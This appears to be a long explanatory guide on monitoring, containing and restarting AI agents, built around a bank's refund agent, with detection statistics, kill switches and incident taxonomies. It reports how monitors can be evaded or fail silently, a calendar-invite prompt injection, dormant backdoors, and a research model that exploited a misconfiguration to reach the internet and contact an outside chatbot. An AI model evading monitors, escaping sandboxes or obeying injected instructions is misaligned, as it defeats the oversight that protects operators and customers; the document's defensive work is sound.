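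Leong tested drift detection on safety classifiers, models that score text for harmful content. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference. It detected 86.8% of the changes without a false alarm in a matching stream that had no change. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 messages on average. However, most of the changed messages were harmful prompts compared with a harmless reference, which is an easy difference to detect. The experiment also measured changes in the mix of scores, not in the classifier's accuracy. False alarms were 5.4 times as frequent on varied traffic like that of a real service, unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic.

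Detection can fail almost completely when a system has no healthy period to use as a baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for declines in long conversations. In one study, the best detector found 6.7% of the changes at a 5% false-alarm rate, hardly better than chance. In another, every measure except the main one caught at most 11% of drifts within 33 turns. The conversations had begun to deteriorate at the first turn, so the examples treated as normal contained the same decline. The bank will have a similar problem if it sets its baseline during a bad month.

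An agent's activity gives a monitor more information. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applied CUSUM to features of each step, such as the text produced, the tools called and the errors returned. On one set of runs, this monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. A simple program caught 60%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, by recalculating the agent's stated total from the results its tools had returned. It caught 96% when it also checked that the agent had made every required tool call.

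The simple program is the better first choice for the bank, because refunds also have totals and required steps. A later test added 64 healthy runs, bringing the total to 127 without a false alarm. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%, which would mean 100 false alarms a day at 5,000 daily conversations. The bank should therefore run the check silently for a week before letting it stop payments.

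### Test prompts and changed models

The bank can also avoid waiting for grades by asking the agent questions whose answers it already knows. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed where the supplier allows it, running tests after every update, and maintaining a few "canary" cases that reveal characteristic behaviour. For the refund agent, one such case might be a customer who asks for the same $40 twice. These tests quickly show whether the agent still handles known cases, but they cannot reveal faults in how it handles kinds of requests that the tests leave out.

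Another kind of test prompt has no right answer and is used only to detect whether the model has changed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for very short prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the response. Even with the randomness setting at its minimum, the model alternates between the two words. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one word appears every time.

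Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days, normally with five such prompts and three requests per prompt each day. Eight services showed a lasting change. The supplier's public record confirmed one of these changes, which happened when the supplier redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. At the prices in the study, hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per service.

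With only three requests per prompt, a model choosing between two equally likely words would give three identical answers a quarter of the time. If the five prompts were independent, this would happen for all five in about one check in 1,024. The study made around 1,200 daily checks, so one or two might have looked like changes by chance alone. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if the result stayed on one side of a threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for at least four. This rule removes most false alarms, but the bank would have to wait four days to confirm a change.

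A company that buys a model through a reseller may also want to know whether it is getting the right one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of items such as numbers or colours. Models have different favourites, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. The test has four steps:

1. Collect 1,000 answers to each of five prompts from a source known to serve the right model.
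2. Ask the reseller's service each question 50 times.
3. For each prompt, calculate how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both services behaved identically.
4. Combine the five results, giving most weight to the prompts with the clearest differences.

An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. For the four models studied in detail, it was correct more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over honest service and 15 possible substitutes. The audits used a 5% false-alarm level, which is too loose for daily use because it would produce about 18 false alarms a year. The bank could reduce that to about one a year by requiring two positive results in a row, provided the results were independent.

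A dishonest reseller could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Disguising the prompts matters less when the supplier has no reason to cheat.

Neither method can show that the agent has become worse. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings could trigger their test even when the model was the same, and a new model might well handle refunds better than the old one. When the bank detects a change, it should rerun its graded test cases and recalibrate its other monitors. Without recalibration, those monitors could raise many false alarms. When Dubey set a monitor's threshold on one model and used it on another, the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs.

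### When nearly every alarm is false

Refund errors are common enough to count, but compromised sessions may be extremely rare, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a detector catches 90% of compromised sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. If attackers compromise one session in 100,000, then 10 million sessions would look like this:

| | Compromised | Clean | Share of alarms that are true |
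|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| Flagged by one detector | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by two independent detectors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Flagged by both, if the second repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% |

At 5,000 sessions a day, the bank would get five false alarms daily and a true one about every three weeks, so staff would soon stop checking them. A real detector might do worse. The best-value general-purpose model that Leong tried as a detector flagged 84% of 49 adversarial prompts and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. At those rates, and with true cases equally rare, about one alarm in 840 would be true.

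A second detector of equal quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's, but they seldom are. Two language models that read the same conversation may both flag it when a worried customer pastes in a scam email and asks whether it is genuine. If the second detector repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms, 96% of the cases that both flag are still false alarms. Shared equipment has a similar effect. Miao and colleagues note that results from different test prompts may depend on one another because the requests share routing or serving conditions.

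An attacker can also try to make two detectors miss the same attack. In one of Leong's experiments, an attacker with full access to two related classifiers got both scores below the alarm level on 11 of 20 prompts.

The bank does better to combine different kinds of evidence. Dubey found that a language model acting as judge caught every case in which an agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases with corrupted information. The CUSUM monitor caught all the corrupted cases on the same data. For the refund agent, a text detector could flag a conversation, and the bank could then check the ledger for money sent to an unfamiliar account. Both checks may still raise a false alarm together, but a pasted scam email that triggers the text detector would not create a transfer in the ledger.

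The chance that an alarm is true also depends on how common compromise is at the time. If the bank learns that criminals are attacking refund agents that week and that perhaps one session in 1,000 is compromised, 47% of the single detector's alarms are true, even though the detector hasn't changed. One flag on an ordinary day should therefore trigger a quick automatic check of the ledger, while the same flag during a known campaign could be enough to declare the session suspected.

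### Entering and leaving a state

A single threshold works poorly when the agent's error rate is close to it. Suppose the bank declares the agent degraded whenever more than 4% of the last 500 graded cases contain a serious error. If the true rate is 4%, chance alone will typically move the measured rate by about 0.9 percentage points either way. The agent would repeatedly enter and leave the degraded state, and staff would keep switching refunds between the agent and human reviewers.

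Separate thresholds prevent this flicker. The bank could declare the state at 4% and end it only below 2.5%. If an agent's true rate were still 4%, its measured rate would have about a 4% chance of falling below 2.5% in any one window. The bank can also require the lower rate to last for a minimum period, as Chauvin and colleagues did with their four-day requirement. If the gap between the thresholds is too wide, though, the agent may stay restricted long after it has recovered.

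After a repair, a fresh run of Wald's test works better than a rolling window, which would still contain cases from before the repair. Calling a failed agent normal is now the more serious mistake. If the bank lowers the chance of that mistake from 5% to 1%, the limit for "normal" moves from −2.99 to −4.60, and a healthy agent needs about 370 graded cases to reach it instead of 240.

Staff must not simply repeat the exit test until the agent passes. If a broken agent has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The bank should allow another attempt only after engineers have found and changed something. If a compromise is suspected, a good error rate does not justify lifting the state.

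### When the monitoring stops

All these thresholds work only while measurements keep arriving. If the measurements stop, the bank should declare the agent's state unknown, because a lack of alarms is no longer evidence that the agent is working.

Software often treats a missing result as a good one. Leong tested reasoning models as safety monitors and limited how many tokens each could produce. At a limit of 16 tokens, three of the models used all their tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no valid score in 100 attempts. The software that read their replies replaced the missing scores with a default, so a dashboard could have shown a working monitor. For one model, harmful prompts with adversarial text attached needed a limit about 2.5 times as high as simple harmless prompts did before half the scores were valid. A monitor could therefore pass a test on simple prompts and still return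 no valid score on harmful ones, although Leong did not separate the effect of harmful content from that of length.

The refund agent's sequential test could go wrong in the same way. If a grading program broke and the software counted each blank grade as a correct case, 97 blanks in a row would take the score from zero to below −2.99, and the bank would declare the agent normal without grading any of those cases. The software must leave the score unchanged for blanks and count them separately.

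*Springdrift* (2026) describes software for running AI agents that uses small probes to test incoming text for signs of an attack. The software treats a probe error as inconclusive, and after three consecutive errors it tells the operator that the probe may be degraded. It does not block requests just because a probe has failed. That may be reasonable for answering questions, but it is risky for issuing refunds, because an attacker who can make the probe fail gets past it.

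"Unknown" differs from "suspected", which requires some evidence of an attacker. "Unknown" can also apply to only one axis. If the grading program stops but the key logs are intact, the bank does not know the quality of the service but may still trust that it controls the system. If the logs disappear and nobody can explain why, the bank can no longer assess the trust axis and should consider whether someone removed them.

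The condition for entering the unknown state should be as exact as for any other state. For example, the bank could declare the quality of refunds unknown when more than a tenth of the expected ledger checks are missing over 30 minutes. Until the checks return, a person would check each refund against the ledger before approving it. To leave the state, staff would insert a known wrong refund into the test stream, confirm that the monitor flags it, and then review the refunds the agent issued unchecked.

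## Deciding when to restrict, stop and restart

Once the bank has declared a state, someone has to act on it. The bank has several options short of shutting the agent down, and a milder one may deal with the problem better and with less disruption.

### Actions between carrying on and stopping

| Action | What happens to the refund agent | State it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | It works as usual while staff check an odd signal | Normal |
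| Restrict tools | It answers questions, but the payment system refuses its refunds | Suspected or unknown |
| Require approval | A person approves each refund | Degraded or suspected, while the queue is short |
| Roll back | Engineers restore last week's model or prompt | Degraded but trusted, after a recent change |
| Isolate | Staff cut off one part, such as the memory or a key, and preserve it | Compromised in that part, or after a control incident |
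| Switch to the fallback | Staff or the rules engine take all new requests | Failed but trusted |
| Stop | The bank ends every conversation and revokes all the agent's access | Compromised in parts that nobody can separate |

The actions are listed roughly from least to most disruptive, but responders shouldn't simply work down the list, because the actions solve different problems. A rollback won't disable a stolen key, for example, and cutting off the refund tool won't stop the agent from misquoting fees. The bank may need to do both in the same incident.

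Isolation is probably the hardest to do well. Staff have to cut off the affected part without destroying the evidence in it, and an agent can often act through several machines. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's workshop identified "authorization-scoped containment" as needing more attention. The term means containing an agent through its permissions instead of its location. For the refund agent, the payment system would refuse every request made with the agent's key, whichever machine sent it.

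Someone has to build these options before the bank needs them. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "bounded deployment" for an AI system whose operator has deliberately limited its authority, its connections and the damage it can do, for example through narrow permissions, human approval and a way to roll back. The paper is about power grids and other critical infrastructure, which has to keep running during an incident. Agent Axiom's *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems*, an informal online guide, suggests two smaller actions the bank could also prepare: pausing writes to the agent's memory, and halting an update that has reached only some customers.

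### The cheapest choice for a suspected compromise

Suppose the security analyst thinks an attacker may be directing the agent's refunds. The bank has three options for the day, with invented costs:

- Carrying on costs nothing if the agent is clean and $2,000,000 if it is compromised.
- Read-only operation costs $2,000 in staff time and removes 95% of that harm, so a compromised agent would still cost the bank $100,000.
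- Stopping costs $40,000 in extra staff and lost business, whether or not the agent is compromised.

If p is the probability of compromise, the expected costs are $2,000,000p for carrying on, $2,000 + $100,000p for read-only operation and $40,000 for stopping. The first two are equal when p = 2,000/1,900,000, or about 0.1%, and the last two are equal when p = 38,000/100,000, or 38%. The bank should therefore carry on below 0.1%, restrict the agent between 0.1% and 38%, and stop it above 38%.

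The earlier detector example gave a 0.9% chance that one alarm was true and an 89% chance when two independent detectors agreed. Those figures were for single sessions, and a compromise confined to one session requires only ending that session. Here, the same percentages stand for the chance that an attacker can direct the agent's refunds across sessions.

| Expected cost | At 0.9% | At 89% |
|---|---|---|
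| Carry on | $18,000 | $1,780,000 |
| Read-only | **$2,900** | $91,000 |
| Stop | $40,000 | **$40,000** |

Even with only a 0.9% probability that the agent is compromised, restricting it has a much lower expected loss than leaving it alone. Many people would find this hard to accept, since more than 99 in 100 such restrictions would turn out to be unnecessary.

The read-only mode is valuable because it lets the bank act early. If the bank could only carry on or stop, it would have to leave the agent running until the chance of compromise reached 2%, then shut down a service that was still 98% likely to be clean.

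If the $2,000,000 builds up evenly over a twelve-hour day, each ten-minute delay in stopping a compromised agent costs about $28,000. At a 0.9% chance of compromise, spending ten minutes checking the ledger first has an expected cost of $250, which is reasonable if the check might clear the agent. At 89%, the expected cost is about $25,000, so staff should stop the agent before checking the ledger.

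### When the harm is permanent or the numbers are guesses

The bank can recover some wrong refunds and absorb the rest, but it cannot take back account details that the agent has shown to strangers. Read-only mode offers little protection against such disclosures because the agent can still read accounts. If the attacker wants data and read-only mode removes only a tenth of the harm, restricting is the cheapest choice only between about 1% and 2.1%. Above that, the bank should stop the agent. A better restriction would also block account lookups, but staff can choose it only if they have considered what the attacker might want.

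Permanent harm also weakens the case for using averages. A large bank can absorb a rare $2,000,000 loss, but a small lender with $1,500,000 in reserve would go out of business and never benefit from the days when continuing was cheaper. The lender should set a maximum acceptable chance of such a loss, even if this means stopping more often than it would to minimize average cost. Being able to undo a stop is another reason to stop early, particularly if the missing evidence will arrive within the hour.

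Gruetzemacher divides catastrophic losses of control into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. No shutdown threshold would help after a loss of the second kind, so preparing for one requires investing beforehand in restricting what an AI could attack.

A rough probability is often enough. The bank doesn't need to know whether the chance is 2% or 20%, because any value between 0.1% and 38% leads to the same action. If the three colleagues guess 5%, 20% and 80% and the bank trusts them equally, it can use the average of 35%, because each option's expected cost changes linearly with the probability. Read-only operation would then have an expected cost of $37,000, slightly less than stopping.

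Some mistakes also cost more than others. If the true chance is 60% and the bank chooses read-only mode, its expected loss is $22,000 higher than if it had stopped the agent. If the true chance is 5% and the bank lets the agent carry on, its expected loss is $93,000 higher than in read-only mode. Restricting the agent is therefore safer when staff have no idea what the chance is.

The estimate that read-only mode removes 95% of the harm deserves more scrutiny than the probability of compromise. If read-only mode removes only 90%, the bank should stop the agent when the probability of compromise reaches 19%, rather than 38%. If it removes 99%, stopping is never the cheapest choice, even when compromise is certain. Staff can test the estimate in advance by having colleagues attack a copy of the agent in read-only mode, whereas the chance of an attack on a given day will always be partly a guess.

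### Commitments made in advance

The three colleagues can do the arithmetic in a minute, but they could spend all morning agreeing on the inputs. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter on running large online services, warns that teams that have not worked through their response beforehand may abandon good practice in a real incident. Nuclear operators and trading firms have long made some of these decisions in advance.

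A US nuclear plant's licence includes **limiting conditions for operation**, which set the lowest level of equipment or performance at which operators may keep running the reactor as normal. Each condition comes with an action and a deadline that apply when it isn't met, even if nobody has shown that an accident is likely. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for one common reactor design, operators who lose one of two emergency cooling trains generally have 72 hours to restore it, then six more hours to shut down the reaction if they haven't. If a plant falls outside a condition and no listed action fits, operators must begin moving towards shutdown within an hour.

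**Emergency action levels** apply to more serious events. They are observable thresholds, such as a radiation reading, that place an event in one of four classes, from an unusual event to a general emergency. Once control room readings show that a plant has passed a level, staff have 15 minutes to assess the event and declare the class. The commission tells plants not to treat those minutes as a chance to avoid declaring by fixing the problem. An emergency director can also use judgement to declare a class when no reading fits.

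Trying to repair a faulty system while it keeps running can make the damage worse. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital began sending faulty stock orders because a technician had left old code on one of its eight servers. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, staff tried to find and fix the problem while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old fault there too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

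European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. The switch does not undo completed trades, so a firm that uses it may still own millions of dollars of unwanted shares. A bank that stops its refund agent likewise has to trace the payments the agent has already made.

The bank can copy much of this by writing conditions that staff can observe, giving each one a deadline, and deciding what happens if nobody finds the cause in time. For instance, if the agent loses one of its two independent refund checks, staff could have four hours to restore it before refunds switch to human approval. The nuclear default for unlisted conditions is also worth copying, because AI systems will produce conditions that nobody thought to list. The rule that lets a senior reactor operator approve a departure from the licence in an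 emergency, when public safety immediately requires it, is worth copying too. The bank's commander might need similar freedom if stopping the agent would also stop customers from blocking stolen cards.

Other parts of the precedents don't transfer. Reactor engineers can base many limits on physics and decades of tests, while the bank's 5% error threshold is based on a few thousand graded cases and a judgement about acceptable harm. A supplier's update might also change the model overnight, which doesn't happen to a reactor's emergency pumps. And an AI agent may look for a way around its limits, unlike a reactor or Knight's software. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. The bank therefore has to put its kill switch where the agent cannot reach it, and test it against an agent that is trying to keep working.

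AI developers make a different kind of advance commitment. Under the frontier safety policies described in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), they test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and attach planned safety measures to each tier of results. The paper proposes these policies as a template for the prevention and warning phases of China's emergency response system. The tiers are based on what a model could do, so they would help the bank choose a model but not decide when to stop one that is misbehaving.

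### Fast and automatic containment

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends that an organisation have at least one containment action that it can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting for a root cause. The company's reason is that an investigation may never trace an AI system's bad behaviour to one defect. It divides the repair into three stages:

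1. In the first hour, staff block inputs that they know are harmful, turn on filters or restrict access.
2. Over the first day, they extend the block to variants of the same problem.
3. Over the following days or weeks, they fix the source, for example by changing the model or its classifiers.

Lists of blocked phrases are for the early stages, and Microsoft warns against relying on them long term. If someone plants a false fee policy, the bank could block the page within minutes, search for copies that afternoon and then change who can edit the policy collection.

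A sixty-minute limit is a useful minimum standard but a poor target for an agent that moves money. The limit runs from when someone declares the incident, which may be hours after the harm began, and Knight's entire disaster took less than an hour. By the bank's figures, an hour of compromise costs about $167,000, four times as much as stopping the agent for the day, so cutting off refunds should take a minute or two.

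The US practices of October 2026 place more emphasis on automatic action. NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to write a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and to build a way to enforce it automatically. When an incident occurs, operators should automatically shut down the affected run and pause similar agents, according to the National Law Review. They should then revoke any credentials the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments and close the routes it could use to return, such as hidden communication channels. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that whether to pause similar agents depends on the incident's severity.

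The Vanguard USA says that the shutdown policies should also cover control failures and monitors that go down or show signs of tampering. Stopping when the monitor fails is sensible for a laboratory running a risky test, because the test can wait. A bank has customers waiting, but on the earlier figures, read-only mode is still worth its cost if there is more than about a one-in-950 chance that an attack caused the monitor to fail. The bank could therefore cut off refunds automatically when the ledger check stops reporting, and keep answering questions.

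OpenAI has built a strict version of this rule for its own research. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model jobs and stops their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue before producing more output. The system stops a job by refusing its next request, so it does not depend on the job's own code. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions. If Control Room becomes unavailable, every request fails.

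A central switch can stop only the jobs that pass through it, so OpenAI keeps checking for models that run outside Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The switch also doesn't shorten the time before someone decides to use it. At normal volume, the bank's agent would start about four conversations during a 35-second shutdown, far fewer than during a silent fault, which can last weeks. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga made this objection when CrowdStrike, another security company, launched a kill switch for AI agents. Parnes said that a brake "doesn't tell you when to press it", according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*.

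Some products do include a rule for when to use the kill switch. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes one that detects records that repeatedly trigger the same task. By default, the limit is five triggers per record in 24 hours, and the switch acts after at least 25 records have exceeded it on three consecutive days. Operators can change these figures and choose whether the switch disables the trigger or only warns people. The defaults suit an agent stuck in a wasteful loop, but someone stealing refunds through an agent could continue for three days before the switch acted.

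The bank's supplier may also stop the agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers that when the company's monitor blocks a request, they should stop sending further actions for that conversation, not retry automatically, and keep the records. This conflicts with how engineers usually make a service reliable. If the bank's software treats the block as an ordinary outage and passes the same task to a backup model, the backup may finish what the monitor stopped. The software has to recognise the block as a possible incident and alert the duty commander.

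An order to stop also needs testing. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. It should run the drill while several agents are working together. The bank could do this on a quiet Sunday with test accounts. It would try each of the agent's keys, look for refunds the agent had scheduled, and check whether the complaints agent had picked up any unfinished tasks.

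### When stopping does too much damage

The guidance so far favours acting quickly. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) focuses more on organisations that shut down more than they need to. It classifies AI systems by whether the operator can see what is going wrong and whether they can contain it. An operator who can stop a system but can't see the cause is likely to overreact. In one example, a company finds personal information in the documents its AI system searches. If the company can't find and isolate the affected files, it may have to shut down the whole system.

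The damage can outlast the incident. In one of the institute's invented scenarios, hidden text in a report makes a company's planning agent ship goods in the middle of the night. The developer insists that the model is normal, the provider blames an unexpected command, and nobody finds the cause. The company goes back to its older, human-operated systems. In a better version of the scenario, software spots the malicious instruction in the agent's logs and stops only that shipment, leaving everything else running. That version assumes near-perfect detection, so it shows what the institute hopes for more than what a company could count on. But the lasting damage in the first version is realistic, and the $40,000 in the bank's calculation doesn't include it.

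IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that when AI is built into business software, it may be unclear whether the supplier or the buyer's chief information officer has the authority to shut it down. The bank should settle this in the contract. Otherwise its commander could order a stop that only the supplier can carry out, or the supplier could withdraw the model without knowing that customers use it to block stolen cards.

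How much damage a shutdown does depends mainly on the fallback. Shelby argues that a fallback which is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but this works only if people are available, still know how to do the job without the AI, and practise it often enough.

Shelby sorts AI components by how easily a firm could manage without them. A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider in acceptable time. It is degradable if the service could revert to a reduced or manual path within its impact tolerance, and irreducible if no workable fallback exists. A customer-service assistant is degradable as long as the firm keeps a staffed contact centre that can handle the volume. If the assistant works well, managers may cut the contact centre to save money without anyone updating the classification.

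If the bank has cut its refund staff and stopping costs $150,000 a day, stopping is never the cheapest choice, because read-only mode costs only $102,000 even when the agent is certainly compromised. If nobody is left to issue refunds by hand, read-only mode becomes expensive too. The bank would then have a financial reason to keep running an agent that it knew an attacker controlled. It should therefore count the cost of keeping trained staff as part of the agent's cost, and rehearse the switch with a full day's volume of requests, not with a few volunteers and easy claims.

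### What counts as restored

The bank needs to distinguish "restarted" from "restored". The agent has restarted when it serves customers again, perhaps with a low limit on refunds. It is restored when the bank lifts the declared state and returns its full permissions. The US practices, as described in the National Law Review, cover the first four conditions below, and Microsoft adds the fifth.

| Condition | Evidence for the refund agent |
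|---|---|
| Staff have rebuilt it from verified copies | The model, software, prompts and tool settings match records from before the compromise |
| The safeguards work | Staff have tested the monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and stop mechanism since the rebuild |
| The new safeguards would have caught the incident | They catch it when staff replay it on a test system |
| Someone has accepted the remaining risk | A named executive has signed a record of what staff could not establish |
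| The watch period has ended | The agent has met closing conditions that the bank set before the restart |

The first four conditions should hold before the agent restarts. The fifth can only be met afterward, so the agent has to run with reduced permissions during the watch period.

Rebuilding an agent is harder than rebuilding ordinary software because the notes in its memory change every day. Staff can replace the model file with a verified copy, but restoring an old copy of the memory can lose genuine notes. If the attack began on Monday night and the last trusted copy dates from Sunday, restoring that copy loses the genuine notes made since then. The bank could store the newer notes separately and let staff return them after checking. It also has to fix the weakness the attacker used, or the same attack will work on the restored agent.

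**Replay** needs care because a model's behaviour varies between runs. If the agent obeys a hidden instruction one time in ten, a single replay has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Staff would need 29 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the agent obey at least once. Microsoft likewise advises organisations to test fixes under varied conditions because a single pass cannot verify them. Under the US practices, the test is whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, which is easier to establish. If the payment system now rejects any refund larger than the original charge, staff can confirm that in a few tries, whatever the model does.

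Someone senior enough to refuse the restart should decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing the relevant risks. The record they sign might state, for instance, that nobody found out how the thief copied the payment key. Such a statement is useful partly because signing it would be uncomfortable.

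When an incident happens during training, the US agencies also ask developers to recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour behind the incident nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if the bank trained its agent on past conversations, it could reinforce Tuesday's fraudulent refunds, which could look like excellent service because the customers who received them were pleased.

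OpenAI's restarts in 2026 illustrate several of these conditions. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access to a long-running model during limited internal use after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. It used those failures to build new tests and began monitoring the model's full sequence of actions. During the two-week training pause that followed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, ran test attacks on them and extended its monitoring. It then resumed training at a smaller scale, according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

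These were sensible steps, but they did not prevent another incident. In September, a research model used a configuration mistake to gain limited internet access, and The Insider reports that it contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI says its monitor caught this. The company again paused training of its most powerful models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, which is a stronger safeguard than monitoring their access more closely.

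### Why a quiet month proves little

After a restart, good behaviour is often enough to conclude that an ordinary fault has gone. For example, a bad setting that causes wrong refunds on half of all days would almost certainly cause one within a week. Good behaviour is weaker evidence that a compromise has ended, because an attacker can choose to wait and a backdoor may do nothing until its trigger appears.

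Suppose the bank thinks there is a 20% chance that its repair missed a problem. After a period without alarms, the remaining chance depends on how often the missed problem would trigger an alarm. For simplicity, assume that a clean agent never triggers a false alarm.

| If the problem is still there, it shows itself | Chance it remains after 7 quiet days | After 30 quiet days |
|---|---|---|
| On half of all days | 0.2% | Almost zero |
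| On one day in 20 | 14.9% | 5.1% |
| Only after the attacker has waited more than a month | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, a compromised agent has about a 70% chance (0.95⁷) of staying quiet for seven days. Multiplying that by the initial 20% chance of compromise gives 0.14, and the chance that the agent is clean is 0.80, so the chance of compromise after seven quiet days is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.80) = 14.9%. On the bank's daily costs, read-only mode remains the cheapest choice until the chance of compromise falls to about 0.1%, which would take 107 quiet days in the middle row. In the bottom row, that chance would stay the same even after a month of quiet days.

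The watch period is still useful for catching mistakes in the rebuild and ordinary faults it introduced. To lower the chance that an attacker remains, the bank has to look for evidence that doesn't depend on how long the attacker is willing to wait. Replacing the payment key immediately closes one route, however long the attacker planned to wait. The bank can also keep the old key as a decoy that grants no access and raises an alarm when anyone tries it. An attempt would show that somebody still has a copy, though the absence of one would again prove very little.

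## How response frameworks and laws classify AI incidents

After containing the agent, staff still have to classify what happened so that the response team can choose a playbook and the bank's lawyers can determine whether they must notify a regulator, and by when. Frameworks and laws define incidents for these purposes, but few of their definitions match the states that responders declare. Even when the bank has correctly declared an agent compromised, the event may qualify as a major incident under one law and not count as an incident under another.

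### Categories based on cause

Participants at NIST's May workshop wanted consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST has proposed two categories. The first covers attacks on an AI system. Raunak and Cihon use the definition based on jeopardy here, so a stolen model or a poisoned dataset counts before it causes harm. The second covers misuse and malfunction. Their working definition for this category requires the AI system to have caused harm, and NIST may count only certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. Their examples of malfunction include hallucinations and flattery that encourages delusions. If the refund agent started misquoting fees, that would not count as a malfunction incident until it had harmed a customer, and NIST might still exclude that kind of harm.

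Guidance for the two categories may also arrive at different times. MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadline for either part of its revised guide and may not produce the part on misuse and malfunction. A bank that based its plan on the cybersecurity part would have a playbook for the stolen payment key but none for an agent that uses last year's fee list.

Misuse is difficult to place in either category. Suppose a fraudster gets the agent to write a letter in the bank's name. Raunak and Cihon treat criminal assistance as misuse, because the AI system is the instrument, not the target. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, argues that misuse becomes a security incident when a hosted model has guardrails and serves a request it is not supposed to serve. On this view, the letter is a security incident if the bank had forbidden the agent to write letters, and misuse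 if nobody had thought to forbid it. The harm to the victim is the same, but staff have a broken safeguard to repair only in the first case.

In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, divides incidents into unintentional ones, such as data drift and unauthorised decisions, and intentional ones, such as backdoors and data poisoning. This division works well for a review written months later, but on the Tuesday morning when refunds doubled, the bank's three colleagues disagreed about whether the incident was intentional.

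The Coalition for Secure AI's framework first lists four types of AI incident: performance failures, security vulnerabilities, ethical and fairness problems, and misuse. It then divides AI *security* incidents into five domains, depending on whether they involve data, the model, its deployment, the infrastructure or users. Model drift appears only in the first list, so a responder who went straight to the security chapter would find no entry for an agent that had simply become less accurate.

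A label can also obscure an incident's cause. The framework's example of "rogue agentic AI" is an agent that closes a curtain when its user says "thanks". This closely resembles a 2025 demonstration in which security researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation, and an ordinary "thanks" triggered them. If the example comes from that demonstration, an attacker directed the agent, and NIST, NSA and CISA would not call it a control incident. A team that classified it as "rogue" might retrain the agent without removing the malicious invitation.

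The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute defines an AI incident as unexpected behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards by more than society or the organisation will tolerate. It accepts that staff often identify the category late, since they may first detect such an event as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and discover the AI system's part in it only when they analyse the cause. The bank should therefore fill in the category provisionally, correct it later, and base its first actions on the declared state.

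### Grading severity

Frameworks are vaguer about severity than about categories. The Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to triage by severity, how far the damage could spread, regulatory exposure and the effect on customers, but its triage steps assign these factors no numbers. National Law Review lists severity scoring among the October 2026 US practices. No common scheme exists yet, so a bank may rate an incident "severity 2" while its supplier rates the same incident "severity 4".

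The Japanese institute's classification by observability and controllability grades something else, the operator's ability to respond.

| The operator can | The institute's term | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither observe nor control | Unmanaged | A supplier keeps the logs and has the only off switch |
| Observe but not control | Limited control | Staff see wrong refunds on the ledger, but only the supplier can revoke the key |
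| Control but not observe | Limited observation | Staff can cut off refunds but have no record of prompts |
| Observe and control | Ideal | Staff trace the refunds to one policy page and block it |

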